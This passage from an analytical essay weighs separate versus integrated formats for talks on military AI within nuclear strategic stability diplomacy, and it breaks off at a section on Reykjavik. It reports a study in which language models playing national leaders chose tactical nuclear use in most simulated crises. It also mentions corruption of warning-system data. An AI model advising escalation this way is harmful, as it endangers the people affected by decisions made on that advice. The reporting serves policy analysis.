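# Military AI in Nuclear Strategic Stability Talks: Separate Track or Part of the Same Negotiation

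## Nuclear strategic stability, military AI and the possible formats for talks

Since the Cold War, nuclear-armed states have held strategic stability talks about how to keep their rivalry from ending in nuclear war. The talks cover nuclear forces and whatever else affects the risk of nuclear war, such as missile defence, space weapons and cyber weapons. In recent years some governments have wanted to add military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces, from software that sorts intelligence or proposes targets to autonomous weapons and systems that warn of a nuclear attack.

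Before two governments can discuss military AI, they have to decide whether to open a separate channel for it or add it to their nuclear talks. This choice determines who takes part and whether a dispute over missiles can end the discussion of AI.

### What strategic stability means

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides strategic stability in its narrow sense into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability exists when nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Arms-race stability exists when nobody has an incentive to build up a nuclear force.

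Some analysts also use the term first-strike stability for the part of crisis stability that depends on the weapons alone. If each side's forces could survive an attack, a calculating leader has nothing to gain by striking first. Crisis stability also depends on fear, rumour and misread signals, so two countries with well-protected forces may still frighten each other into war. Reducing one kind of instability can also worsen another. A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can build more of them, which improves first-strike stability but contributes to an arms race.

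Others use "strategic stability" more loosely. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies it to countries that perceive a stable balance of both capabilities and intentions, so that any war between them would be deliberate. Some governments use it for the whole political and military relationship. Russia and China, for example, issued a joint statement on "global strategic stability" in May 2025, which Su and colleagues cite for the two governments' call for multilateral work on military AI. Under this broad meaning, AI belongs in strategic stability talks from the start, whereas under the narrow one somebody first has to show that a given use of AI changes the incentive to strike or to build more weapons.

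Strategic stability in the narrow sense depends almost entirely on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. This capability requires weapons that an attacker cannot find or cannot destroy in one strike, such as submarines at sea, missiles on moving trucks, and silos too numerous to hit at once. When both sides have it, they are mutually vulnerable, meaning each can destroy the other even after being struck first, whether or not either admits it. Deterrence theory mostly treats this condition as a good thing. If one side loses its second-strike capability, the stronger power may be tempted to attack in a crisis, and the weaker one has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons. Each side's incentive to strike first grows because it can see the other's.

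### The balance between the parties

A country's confidence in its second strike depends a good deal on how many weapons it has. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, provides the most widely used public estimates of warhead numbers. The table gives its figures for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile adds usable warheads in storage, and the total inventory adds retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

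| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to check. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and France announced in March 2026 that it would stop too. Even the large figures are uncertain. The head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 that month, about 200 more than the figure in the table. Kristensen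 and Korda themselves say there is considerable uncertainty in their small deployed figures for China and India.

The United States and Russia together hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable nuclear warheads. Their deployed forces are almost equal, and neither could realistically hope to disarm the other.

An asymmetric deterrence relationship is one in which the two sides' nuclear or conventional forces differ greatly in size or quality. The US stockpile is about six times China's, and China's is more than three times India's. This matters for AI because the same improvement in an opponent's sensors could be catastrophic for a small arsenal but only a minor problem for a large one, as a rough calculation shows. If a country has *N* warheads and a surprise attack destroys each with probability *p*, then on average *N*(1 − *p*) survive. At *p* = 0.9, the United States would keep 370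 warheads, China 62 and North Korea 6. If better tracking raised *p* to 0.95, every survivor count would halve. The United States would still have 185 warheads to retaliate with, but North Korea would have 3, which a missile defence system might stop. Real outcomes also depend on where the warheads are and how many are ready to fire.

In a contested deterrence relationship, one side refuses to accept the other's nuclear status, or its ability to retaliate, as a basis for talks. This can happen even when the two sides have similar numbers of warheads. India and Pakistan have nearly equal stockpiles, but the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. India and Pakistan are outside the treaty, as are Israel and North Korea, and a government that does not want to negotiate with one of these four as a nuclear power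 can cite the treaty. A relationship can also be both asymmetric and contested. For example, the United States and China have long disagreed over whether Washington should acknowledge mutual vulnerability.

### How AI bears on nuclear risk

AI can affect the risk of nuclear war by working inside the systems that control nuclear weapons, by helping non-nuclear weapons and sensors threaten nuclear forces, or by causing an accident that escalates. Governments can discuss some of these dangers without discussing their nuclear forces, but not others, and the choice between a separate track and a single negotiation depends on this difference.

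**Warning and decision support.** Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. NC3 has used automation for decades. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. The system involved no machine learning, and Horowitz uses the case to ask what would happen if a future officer in Petrov's position had a much better machine and therefore trusted it more. Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without looking for errors.

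The habit is dangerous because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system catches 99.9 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. When the alarm sounds, the odds are still about a hundred to one that it is false. An officer who believes the alarm because the system is nearly always right is therefore making a mistake. Engineers also cannot easily measure the error rates, because they lack data from real nuclear attacks and must train the system on simulated data. An adversary might also corrupt that data or feed the sensors false signals.

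Horowitz himself makes a respectable case for the other side. Faster recognition of a launch could give a leader more minutes to think, and armed forces want reliable systems, test them heavily and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. He concedes that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter. According to Kristensen and Korda, the current working assumption is that AI in NC3 is used mainly for support jobs such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, though secrecy makes that hard to confirm.

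Language models that advise decision-makers are a newer worry. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and each model used them in 64 to 86 per cent of the games it played. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, the simulation's random accidents turned an already extreme move into all-out war. The states were fictional, their capabilities were stylised, and the deadlines that seemed to drive the worst escalation were not tested separately from the scenarios they appeared in. The models have also since been superseded. The results are therefore better evidence of how these models behave in a game than of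 the advice a real government would get.

Governments can discuss AI in NC3 without discussing nuclear forces, up to a point. The easy part is a human control commitment, a political pledge that humans, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons, because a government can make one without revealing anything about its arsenal. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces the use of this wording in different forums. France, Britain and the United States put it in a 2022 working paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, and in September 2024 more than 60 countries endorsed the same language at an international summit on military AI. China attended the summit but did not endorse the language.

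The United States dropped even this sentence from its 2023 declaration on responsible military AI after consulting other countries. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that a rule about human control might make a nuclear strike ordered by a human seem legitimate.

It is harder to define what humans must control. The 2022 wording covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, but no government has fully spelled out which actions those are. To do so, a government would have to describe how its warning data reach its leaders, how long they have to decide, and whether it plans to launch before incoming warheads land. Two governments may not mean the same thing by NC3. Su and colleagues report that the Chinese usage refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American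 one covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision and force direction. Delegates can agree on the pledge without nuclear officials, but they need those officials to give it much content.

AI could help sensors and conventional weapons threaten nuclear forces without being part of any nuclear weapon system. Drones that stay aloft for long periods could watch for mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. Algorithms could then merge the reports fast enough to track these targets in close to real time. If its adversary also had accurate conventional missiles, a country might start to doubt its ability to launch a second strike.

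Horowitz is sceptical that this would work soon. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at once, relay their positions and hit them before they moved. Small underwater drones have limited power and trouble communicating, and watching even the known chokepoints would take a very large number of sensors.

Governments act on what they fear an opponent may be able to do, and strong powers have such fears too. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, that recommended road-mobile missiles in part because AI-aided submarine hunting might endanger the US fleet. They also quote scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing on Chinese and Russian worries that mobile launchers could be tracked.

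A government that fears AI-aided tracking of its nuclear forces can respond by building more missiles or by adopting launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack. Launch on warning makes the state more dependent on its warning system. The US Defense Department assesses that China's satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Such short timelines strengthen the case for more automation in NC3, so the fear of AI-aided tracking can also increase the danger of a false alarm. Horowitz's main claim is that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it should be to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems.

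Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has already damaged Russian nuclear forces with AI-guided conventional weapons. Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones with AI-assisted navigation and target recognition have hit Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia had about 67 strategic bombers before 2025 and about 60 after that year's drone attacks.

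This danger is very hard to discuss without discussing nuclear forces. Software that recognises tanks in satellite photographs can also recognise missile launchers, and the second use is destabilising only because of its target. A delegation that wanted limits would have to say which of its submarines or launchers it feared for, and so discuss the weaknesses of its own deterrent. Su and colleagues suggest steps to keep drones from targeting nuclear infrastructure, but even these would require some shared understanding of which sites count.

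**Accidents with autonomous and cyber systems.** An uncrewed vessel might ram a warship, or a drone might fire on the wrong target, and the other side might assume the act had been ordered. Cyber operations raise a similar problem, because many military networks carry both conventional and nuclear traffic. An intruder who wanted only to spy or to disable a conventional system might end up inside a network that also serves nuclear command. Experts from China and the United States have jointly identified this danger, along with the possibility that a third party might stage an attack to provoke a conflict between the two countries.

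Governments can discuss most of this without discussing warheads, and they have long experience of doing so. They usually rely on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or advance notice of missile tests, meant to prevent misreading rather than to limit weapons. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met, regardless of what they were carrying. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on that model, a forum in which armed forces would share information about their deployment of machine-learning systems.

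Some military AI issues cannot easily be separated from talks on nuclear forces. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and negotiators could not discuss accidents involving it without discussing nuclear forces. Underwater drones that operate near missile submarines pose the same difficulty. So do cyber operations against shared networks, since a promise to stay out of nuclear command systems means little unless the side making it has some idea where those systems are.

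### Separate, integrated and umbrella formats

Governments have no fixed vocabulary for the formats of such talks, but the formats differ in four ways: what the delegates may discuss and agree (the mandate), which people and ministries take part (the delegation), when they meet (the calendar), and whether a result on one subject has to wait for a result on another (the conditions).

| | Separate track | Integrated track | Umbrella format |
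|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Military AI alone | Strategic stability, with AI as one item | One negotiation divided among working groups, one of which takes AI |
| Delegation | Its own | The same as for nuclear weapons | Specialists in each group, under common leadership |
| Calendar | Its own | That of the nuclear talks | Common rounds, with groups meeting in parallel |
| Conditions | None that depend on the nuclear talks | AI waits if the nuclear talks stop | For the parties to settle: results can stand alone or depend on one another |

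The last row is the most difficult. Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another, and delinking means removing that condition. Linkage is easiest to see under an umbrella format, where one side can insist that nothing agreed in the AI group takes effect until the missile group finishes. It can also affect a separate track. Even if two governments give their AI channel its own mandate and dates, one of them may cancel the next meeting in protest at an arms sale or a new missile. The track is formally independent, but its survival depends on the rest of the relationship. It therefore helps to check both what a format's documents provide and what happened the last time the two sides fell out.

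Actual talks also mix these formats. Two governments may hold a general dialogue on AI that covers military uses along with civilian risks and other subjects. This is close to a separate track, but the delegates may come from science or trade ministries and have no authority over weapons. Governments in a nuclear dialogue may set up a small expert group on AI that comes to meet on its own schedule.

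Track 1 talks are official diplomacy between governments, while Track 2 talks are between non-governmental experts, often with officials' knowledge. Track 2 experts can discuss awkward subjects that officials may not be allowed to raise, such as submarine tracking, but they cannot make commitments on a government's behalf. Ideas often start in Track 2 and move to Track 1 if a government likes them.

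So far states have mostly discussed the combination of AI and nuclear weapons in forums created for other purposes. As of March 2025, Su and colleagues found no governance framework specifically for the combination; it had come up only within broader efforts on AI or on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly later adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In their October 2025 report, Su and colleagues judged a dedicated forum unrealistic, given the distrust among nuclear-armed states and the large gaps in their AI capabilities. The existing forums also have limits. The five-power process excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under a convention on conventional arms.

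## The arguments for a separate track and for an integrated one

Analysts who want nuclear-armed states to discuss military AI disagree about whether to do so in nuclear talks. Some fear that disputes over missiles and wars would spread to AI if the same delegates handled both subjects. Others think the worst dangers of military AI come from its effect on nuclear forces, and that AI specialists meeting on their own would miss them. In 2026 two policy institutes proposed starting with AI, because rivals that refuse to discuss their warheads may be willing to discuss AI.

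### The case for a dedicated forum

At a July 2024 meeting in Geneva to prepare for the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many diplomats asked for more discussion of AI. They hoped that a shared interest in avoiding AI accidents would help countries cooperate even though they disagreed about other nuclear questions. Lindsay Rand (2024), a researcher at Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* that the treaty's meetings were already so contentious that a new and complicated subject might distract from more pressing ones.

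Some nuclear officials have had the same reaction. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, says in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, that people who work on nuclear weapons ask why they should take up AI when they have "a lot of other problems", such as delays in replacing old weapons. Their time is limited, but a short agenda does not guarantee agreement. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that at the treaty's 2026 review conference the chair cut the draft final document down to the treaty's most basic principles, and the parties still could not agree on it.

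Rand's more serious worry is issue linkage. A government that fears a first strike could destroy most of its missiles has a reason to use AI to speed up its decisions, so that it could fire before it lost them. If a rival asks it to keep AI out of its command system, it may agree only if the rival gives up some of the weapons that threaten its missiles. If the rival refuses, the two sides get neither an AI rule nor arms cuts. As a precedent, Rand cites Russia, which has repeatedly refused arms control talks during its war in Ukraine, saying it cannot compartmentalise matters of strategic stability.

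She proposes a new forum for AI alone, modelled on a UN expert group that discusses autonomous weapons. Engineers, strategists and policymakers would start with narrow subjects, such as how inspectors might use AI to analyse satellite images when checking an arms agreement, and what to do when governments dispute the result. AI in nuclear command and control would come later, because governments disagree about it more. The group would develop a common technical vocabulary and standards for evaluating AI systems, and pass its findings to the treaty meetings and the five-power process. Rand also hopes governments will take some precautions on their own, without waiting for a formal agreement.

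This would delay the linkage problem without solving it. A government that demands arms cuts in exchange for an AI rule does so because its missiles are vulnerable, and they will be just as vulnerable when the specialists report. Her opening topics also leave out the uses of AI that could most directly cause a nuclear war. Still, delegates who already share definitions have less to argue about, and a technical agreement on satellite images would be useful even if the wider nuclear talks failed.

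### The case for bringing AI into nuclear diplomacy

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has argued for closer integration. Its *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) recommended making military AI a "fundamental pillar" of American diplomacy with China on nuclear weapons and strategic stability. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes and three colleagues, extended the advice to Russia. It recommended that the United States include AI in its diplomacy on nuclear and other strategic risks, and include nuclear questions in its talks about AI.

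They argue that, whether AI works inside nuclear command or threatens nuclear forces from outside, the danger depends on what role humans keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. AI engineers can say a lot about human oversight and system failures. It is harder for them to judge whether AI favours the attacker, because that depends on how many launchers the defender has, how the launchers move and how quickly an attacker could hit them. Nuclear planners have this knowledge, which most AI specialists lack.

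A government could meet this need by sending nuclear planners to a separate AI meeting, so the argument supports mixed delegations better than a single negotiation. The case for integration is stronger when a government will accept a limit on AI only in return for a limit on something else. Two delegations with separate mandates cannot make that trade unless someone with authority over both arranges it.

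CNAS has never proposed putting everything into one negotiation. Its 2023 report also called for confidence-building measures specific to military AI, and for crisis channels with China unrelated to AI. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Stokes and Daniel Remler, proposed that American and Chinese experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. It also proposed that the two governments discuss conventional weapons, including what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or one country's drone ship collides with the other's. Neither proposal depends on progress in nuclear arms control.

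Stokes and Remler call military AI "the most tractable issue" between Washington and Beijing, but they are comparing it with other AI issues, such as misuse and commercial competition. Some critics think diplomacy encourages concessions to Beijing, and Stokes and Remler reply that talks also let Washington deliver warnings. Others expect an agreement to restrict the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler concede that China has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but reply that Washington already has a published policy on military AI and would mainly be asking China to adopt similar practices. That reply works for norms of conduct, but it would not reassure anyone about a limit on hidden software.

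### Using AI to open nuclear talks

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) the day before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. It took China's refusal to discuss warhead numbers as settled and looked for something else the two leaders could talk about. It suggested that one side describe how it saw a particular military system of the other's, especially one that used AI, and how it feared that system could lead to nuclear escalation. The other side would then correct any mistakes. Chatham House thought this could be a first step towards a strategic stability dialogue. It also proposed that the two governments plan how to contact each other in an emergency caused by AI, perhaps through a dedicated hotline, and suggested space as another subject they could discuss without mentioning stockpiles.

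Rand and Chatham House would both start with AI and bring the results into nuclear diplomacy later. Rand wants to keep nuclear disputes out of the AI discussion until specialists have results to present, while Chatham House hopes the discussion will widen.

Perry World House launched a project on a similar idea in November 2026. It argues that nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on governments' existing interest in managing AI, and that agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. The institute thinks diplomats can keep up with AI because what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb it, and that is slow enough for an agreement reached now to cover capabilities that will still be developing for years. Private companies build much of the technology, which makes any agreement less certain, but it also means that some testing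 standards are already public, and negotiators can refer to those more easily than to classified programmes.

The institute also mentions that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new. This may be the hardest obstacle, because a government can fully understand the risks and still prefer to wait until it knows which weapons will give it an advantage.

China also has a particular reason to be cautious about Chatham House's proposal. If Beijing does not want to discuss its arsenal and knows that the AI talks are supposed to lead to that, it can keep the talks narrow or stay away. The side with fewer weapons also takes a greater risk when it describes its fears. An American official loses little by saying that a Chinese drone looks threatening, but a Chinese official who explains which American sensors endanger China's mobile missiles also reveals how to find the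 missiles.

Earlier attempts to start with easier conversations have a mixed record. Van der Horst and Niu, in *Navigating Multipolarity*, describe a semi-official dialogue on nuclear issues that American and Chinese participants held in Beijing and Hawaii for about 15 years. It never led to sustained official talks, and it ended in 2019 after losing momentum. Van der Horst and Niu note that the slower a gradual process is, the more time opponents have to destroy the trust it builds. Some participants still valued the dialogue because it gave both sides a common vocabulary and helped them avoid misunderstandings.

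### What linkage does to a negotiation

Rand treats linkage as a danger, while negotiators have often used it to reach agreements. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, explains how linkage can either help or hinder a deal. Negotiators choose which issues to include, and they can reach a deal only if some outcome leaves every side better off than no deal. Theorists call the set of such outcomes the zone of possible agreement. Adding or removing an issue can create or enlarge this zone, or shrink or destroy it. A powerful side may also add an issue simply to extract a one-sided gain.

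The table shows two cases with invented numbers. Each number is an item's value to government A or B compared with having no agreement, and a government signs only if its total is above zero.

| Proposal | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | | | |
| AI pledge alone | +2 | +1 | Both sign |
| Warhead limit alone | +5 | −8 | B refuses |
| AI pledge and warhead limit together | +7 | −7 | B refuses |
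| **Case 2** | | | |
| Limit on B's missiles alone | +4 | −1 | B refuses |
| Limit on A's missile defences alone | −2 | +5 | A refuses |
| Both limits together | +2 | +4 | Both sign |

In case 1, both governments want the AI pledge, but they lose it if A insists on including the warhead limit. A might insist anyway, hoping that B will give in. This threat is weak because B would give up only the 1 point it would have gained from the pledge by refusing, but would lose 7 points by accepting the package. A would lose 2 points by carrying out the threat. A also could not rescue the package by offering B something else in return, because B would lose 3 points more from the warhead limit than A would gain, which cancels their combined gain from the pledge.

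In case 2, each government wants something that the other will not give up without getting something in return. Each values what it gets more than what it gives up, so they can trade. Van der Horst and Niu cite the first US–Soviet strategic arms talks as a real example. Washington wanted to limit Soviet missiles, and Moscow feared that American missile defences would weaken its deterrent. The two governments agreed to limit both in a single package, the SALT I interim agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

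If A and B knew all these numbers, they would sign the AI pledge by itself and link only the limits that depended on each other. Real governments do not know each other's numbers and have a reason to exaggerate what they would give up. B might also withhold the pledge as a bargaining chip, even though it wants the pledge. Sebenius warns that complexity, transaction costs, the demand for information and organisational problems can all upset the simple analysis.

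An umbrella format makes selective linkage possible. Van der Horst and Niu suggest parallel working groups on nuclear modernisation, missile defence and emerging technologies. They also discuss the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". In case 1, that rule would make the AI pledge wait for a warhead limit that B will never accept. Negotiators can prevent this by letting some results take effect early, or by dropping the condition later, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s when it stopped tying a missile treaty to limits on space weapons.

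The same arithmetic limits how large a nuclear concession an AI pledge can offset. Suppose A wants B to give advance notice of missile tests, which is worth +3 to A and −0.5 to B. B would refuse this as a separate deal, but combining it with the AI pledge leaves B with a net gain of 0.5, so both would sign. B would again refuse the package if the nuclear concession were worse than −1 for B. When an AI agreement is easy to reach, it is often because neither side gives up or gains much, so it cannot offset large concessions on warheads. Chatham House's proposal relies instead on the two governments learning from each other.

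There is evidence from outside nuclear diplomacy that linkage can work. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compares similar alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945 with and without an offer of trade benefits, and finds that the offers substantially raised the chance of an agreement. The comparison includes failed negotiations, which a study of signed treaties alone would leave out. But the governments in these cases were considering an alliance, and the added issue was an offer, so the study gives little guidance on what happens when a rival adds a demand.

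Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, found that linking farm trade to industrial trade gave other groups a stake in the outcome and helped to overcome the farm lobbies that often block agricultural reform. International institutions made the linkage more credible. Nuclear and AI negotiators have no equivalent institution that could hold a package together. It is also hard to name a domestic group that would gain as directly from an AI–nuclear package as industrial exporters do from a trade deal.

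McKibben (2016) argues in *To Link or Not to Link?* that states add and remove issues to shift the outcome of a negotiation in their favour, and that their choice depends on the effects of an agreement and the consequences of failure. A government that would not much mind if nuclear talks failed can risk adding a difficult demand, so a government that proposes including AI does not necessarily want a deal on AI.

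### What happens when one set of talks stops

Even if neither side uses linkage as a tactic, trouble in one subject can stall both when they share a channel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nuclear talks have a 40 per cent chance of freezing in any year, AI talks have a 20 per cent chance, and the causes are independent. If a freeze in either subject stops the whole channel, the channel has a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance of running through the year without a stop, and a 52 per cent chance of stopping.

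With separate channels, AI talks would stop in 20 per cent of years and nuclear talks in 40 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for integrated talks. Both would stop in the same year 8 per cent of the time, so the two governments would have at least one channel open in 92 per cent of years. In this example, integration also harms the nuclear talks, because a quarrel about AI can interrupt them.

Supporters of integration could answer that governments are less willing to walk away from talks that matter more to them, so a valuable AI discussion would make them less likely to suspend the joint channel. This could be true, but the effect would have to be large. For the nuclear talks to be no worse off than they were alone, the chance of a freeze over nuclear issues would have to fall from 40 per cent to 25 per cent. Even then, the AI talks would stop twice as often as in their own channel.

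The case for separation weakens much more if the same event freezes both channels. Suppose that, over 100 years, political crises halt all official talks in 36 years, missile disputes halt only the nuclear talks in another 4, and nothing else halts the AI talks. A single channel would stop in 40 years and a separate AI channel in 36. Separation therefore adds 4 years of AI talks, compared with 32 in the earlier example, although the nuclear talks freeze equally often in both examples.

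Which example is more realistic depends on why governments suspend talks. Van der Horst and Niu report that China has in recent years made official strategic stability talks conditional on the state of the whole relationship, while the United States has wanted to continue them regardless. If Beijing treats AI talks the same way, a dispute over Taiwan could stop them, whatever their mandate.

### The record of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons

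The group Rand uses as a model for a dedicated forum has been running for about a decade, so its record offers a test of her proposal. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group discusses lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike, and nuclear forces are not on its agenda. It has its own mandate and experts, and it reports to the treaty's parties, who decide by consensus.

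Disputes over other issues have disrupted the group's work. Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Russian delegation complained that sanctions made it harder for its experts to travel to Geneva. Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, reports that Russia held up two of the meeting's five days and then allowed only informal discussion. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that the treaty's parties also had to hold their annual meeting informally in November 2024 because Russia wanted restrictions on observers.

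The dispute over observers returned in November 2026, just before the treaty's review conference. *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026) traces it to the European Union, an observer that had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised" way, and wanted the whole segment to stop if any party complained of a breach. Two smaller meetings ended without an agenda. When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too (The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*).

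These episodes support part of Rand's argument by showing how easily an unrelated conflict can enter a discussion of military technology. They also show that a dedicated forum does not prevent this. The group belongs to an older treaty body and has that body's members, observers and rules. A new AI forum for nuclear-armed states could leave out the observers, but Russia and its opponents would still take part.

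The group kept meeting, including in March 2022, when official US–Russian nuclear talks had almost completely stopped. This counts in favour of a separate forum, although having many members also helped. The treaty has 128 parties, so Washington could not end the meetings by refusing to see the Russians, as it could in a channel between the two governments.

The group's technical work has been slow. According to Rand, it still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapons system in 2024. In September 2026 the experts adopted a report with elements of a possible agreement. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) describes this as a consensus that left open whether the rules would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns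 for a treaty, but the two descriptions are compatible.

The review conference then had to decide what to do with the experts' work. In Rand's model, technical findings would pass to a political body at this step. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel did not, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough.

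In Løvold's account, supporters began with a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By about two o'clock on the last night, the draft offered only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", which would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Some diplomats took a more favourable view. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Reaching Critical Will's *UN begins new round of talks on autonomous weapon systems* recounts that in December 2021 a few governments developing such weapons agreed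 to only ten more days of discussion.

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules because they want to develop autonomous weapons with few restrictions, and they would want the same in any other forum. In October 2026, a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations passed by 163 votes to 5. Four of the five opponents (the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea) have nuclear weapons, and China abstained. A forum on AI and nuclear weapons would need several of these governments to agree, without pressure from the 163 states that voted in favour.

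Rand's proposal is more modest than the campaign for a treaty. She wants specialists to start with narrow uses of AI and shared vocabulary, while the UN group took on an entire class of weapons that its most powerful members were already building. The UN group's failure to produce binding rules is therefore weak evidence about whether a smaller group could agree on how to test image-analysis software. But the UN group's experience suggests that technical agreement can take many years, and that governments can still weaken the result in a single night when the experts hand it over.

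## The US–Soviet Nuclear and Space Talks, 1985–1991

From 1985 to 1991, American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva discussed nuclear missiles together with space-based missile defences, which nobody had yet deployed. At first the Soviet Union would not sign any missile treaty unless the United States accepted limits on these defences. It dropped the condition for one class of missiles in 1987 and for the rest in 1989, and a treaty followed each time.

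### An umbrella with three groups

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on weapons, some of them in orbit, that would destroy missiles in flight. Soviet leaders thought SDI would make an American first strike more likely, because even a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles that survived such a strike. According to *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2024), a memoir by the diplomat who led the Soviet delegation from 1989, Soviet leaders also feared that weapons in space could destroy satellites.

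SDI also strained the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly restricted missile defences. The Reagan administration adopted a "broad interpretation" of the treaty that would allow tests in space, while Moscow wanted to confine research and tests to laboratories. Twenty years earlier the positions had been reversed, with Washington proposing limits while the Soviet Union built defences around Moscow.

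The Soviet delegation walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles in late 1983, and the two governments spent more than a year finding a way to resume. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces Reagan's instructions for the decisive meeting, which were to keep strategic and intermediate-range missiles separate, avoid a forum on space alone, and protect SDI. In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on an umbrella format with three groups. The first would discuss strategic arms, the long-range weapons with which each country could hit the other's homeland. The second would cover intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), mostly missiles based in or aimed at Europe, and the third would cover defence and space.

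Their joint statement said that the two sides would consider and resolve all these questions "in their interrelationship". The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Shultz would not say whether progress in one group depended on progress in another. But Gromyko said the talks "would be blown up" if the United States went ahead with an arms race in space (The Harvard Crimson's *Gromyko Assails U.S. Star Wars Proposal*). He accepted that a ban on research would be hard to verify, but said nobody could guarantee that research would not lead to testing and deployment.

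### The failure at Reykjavik

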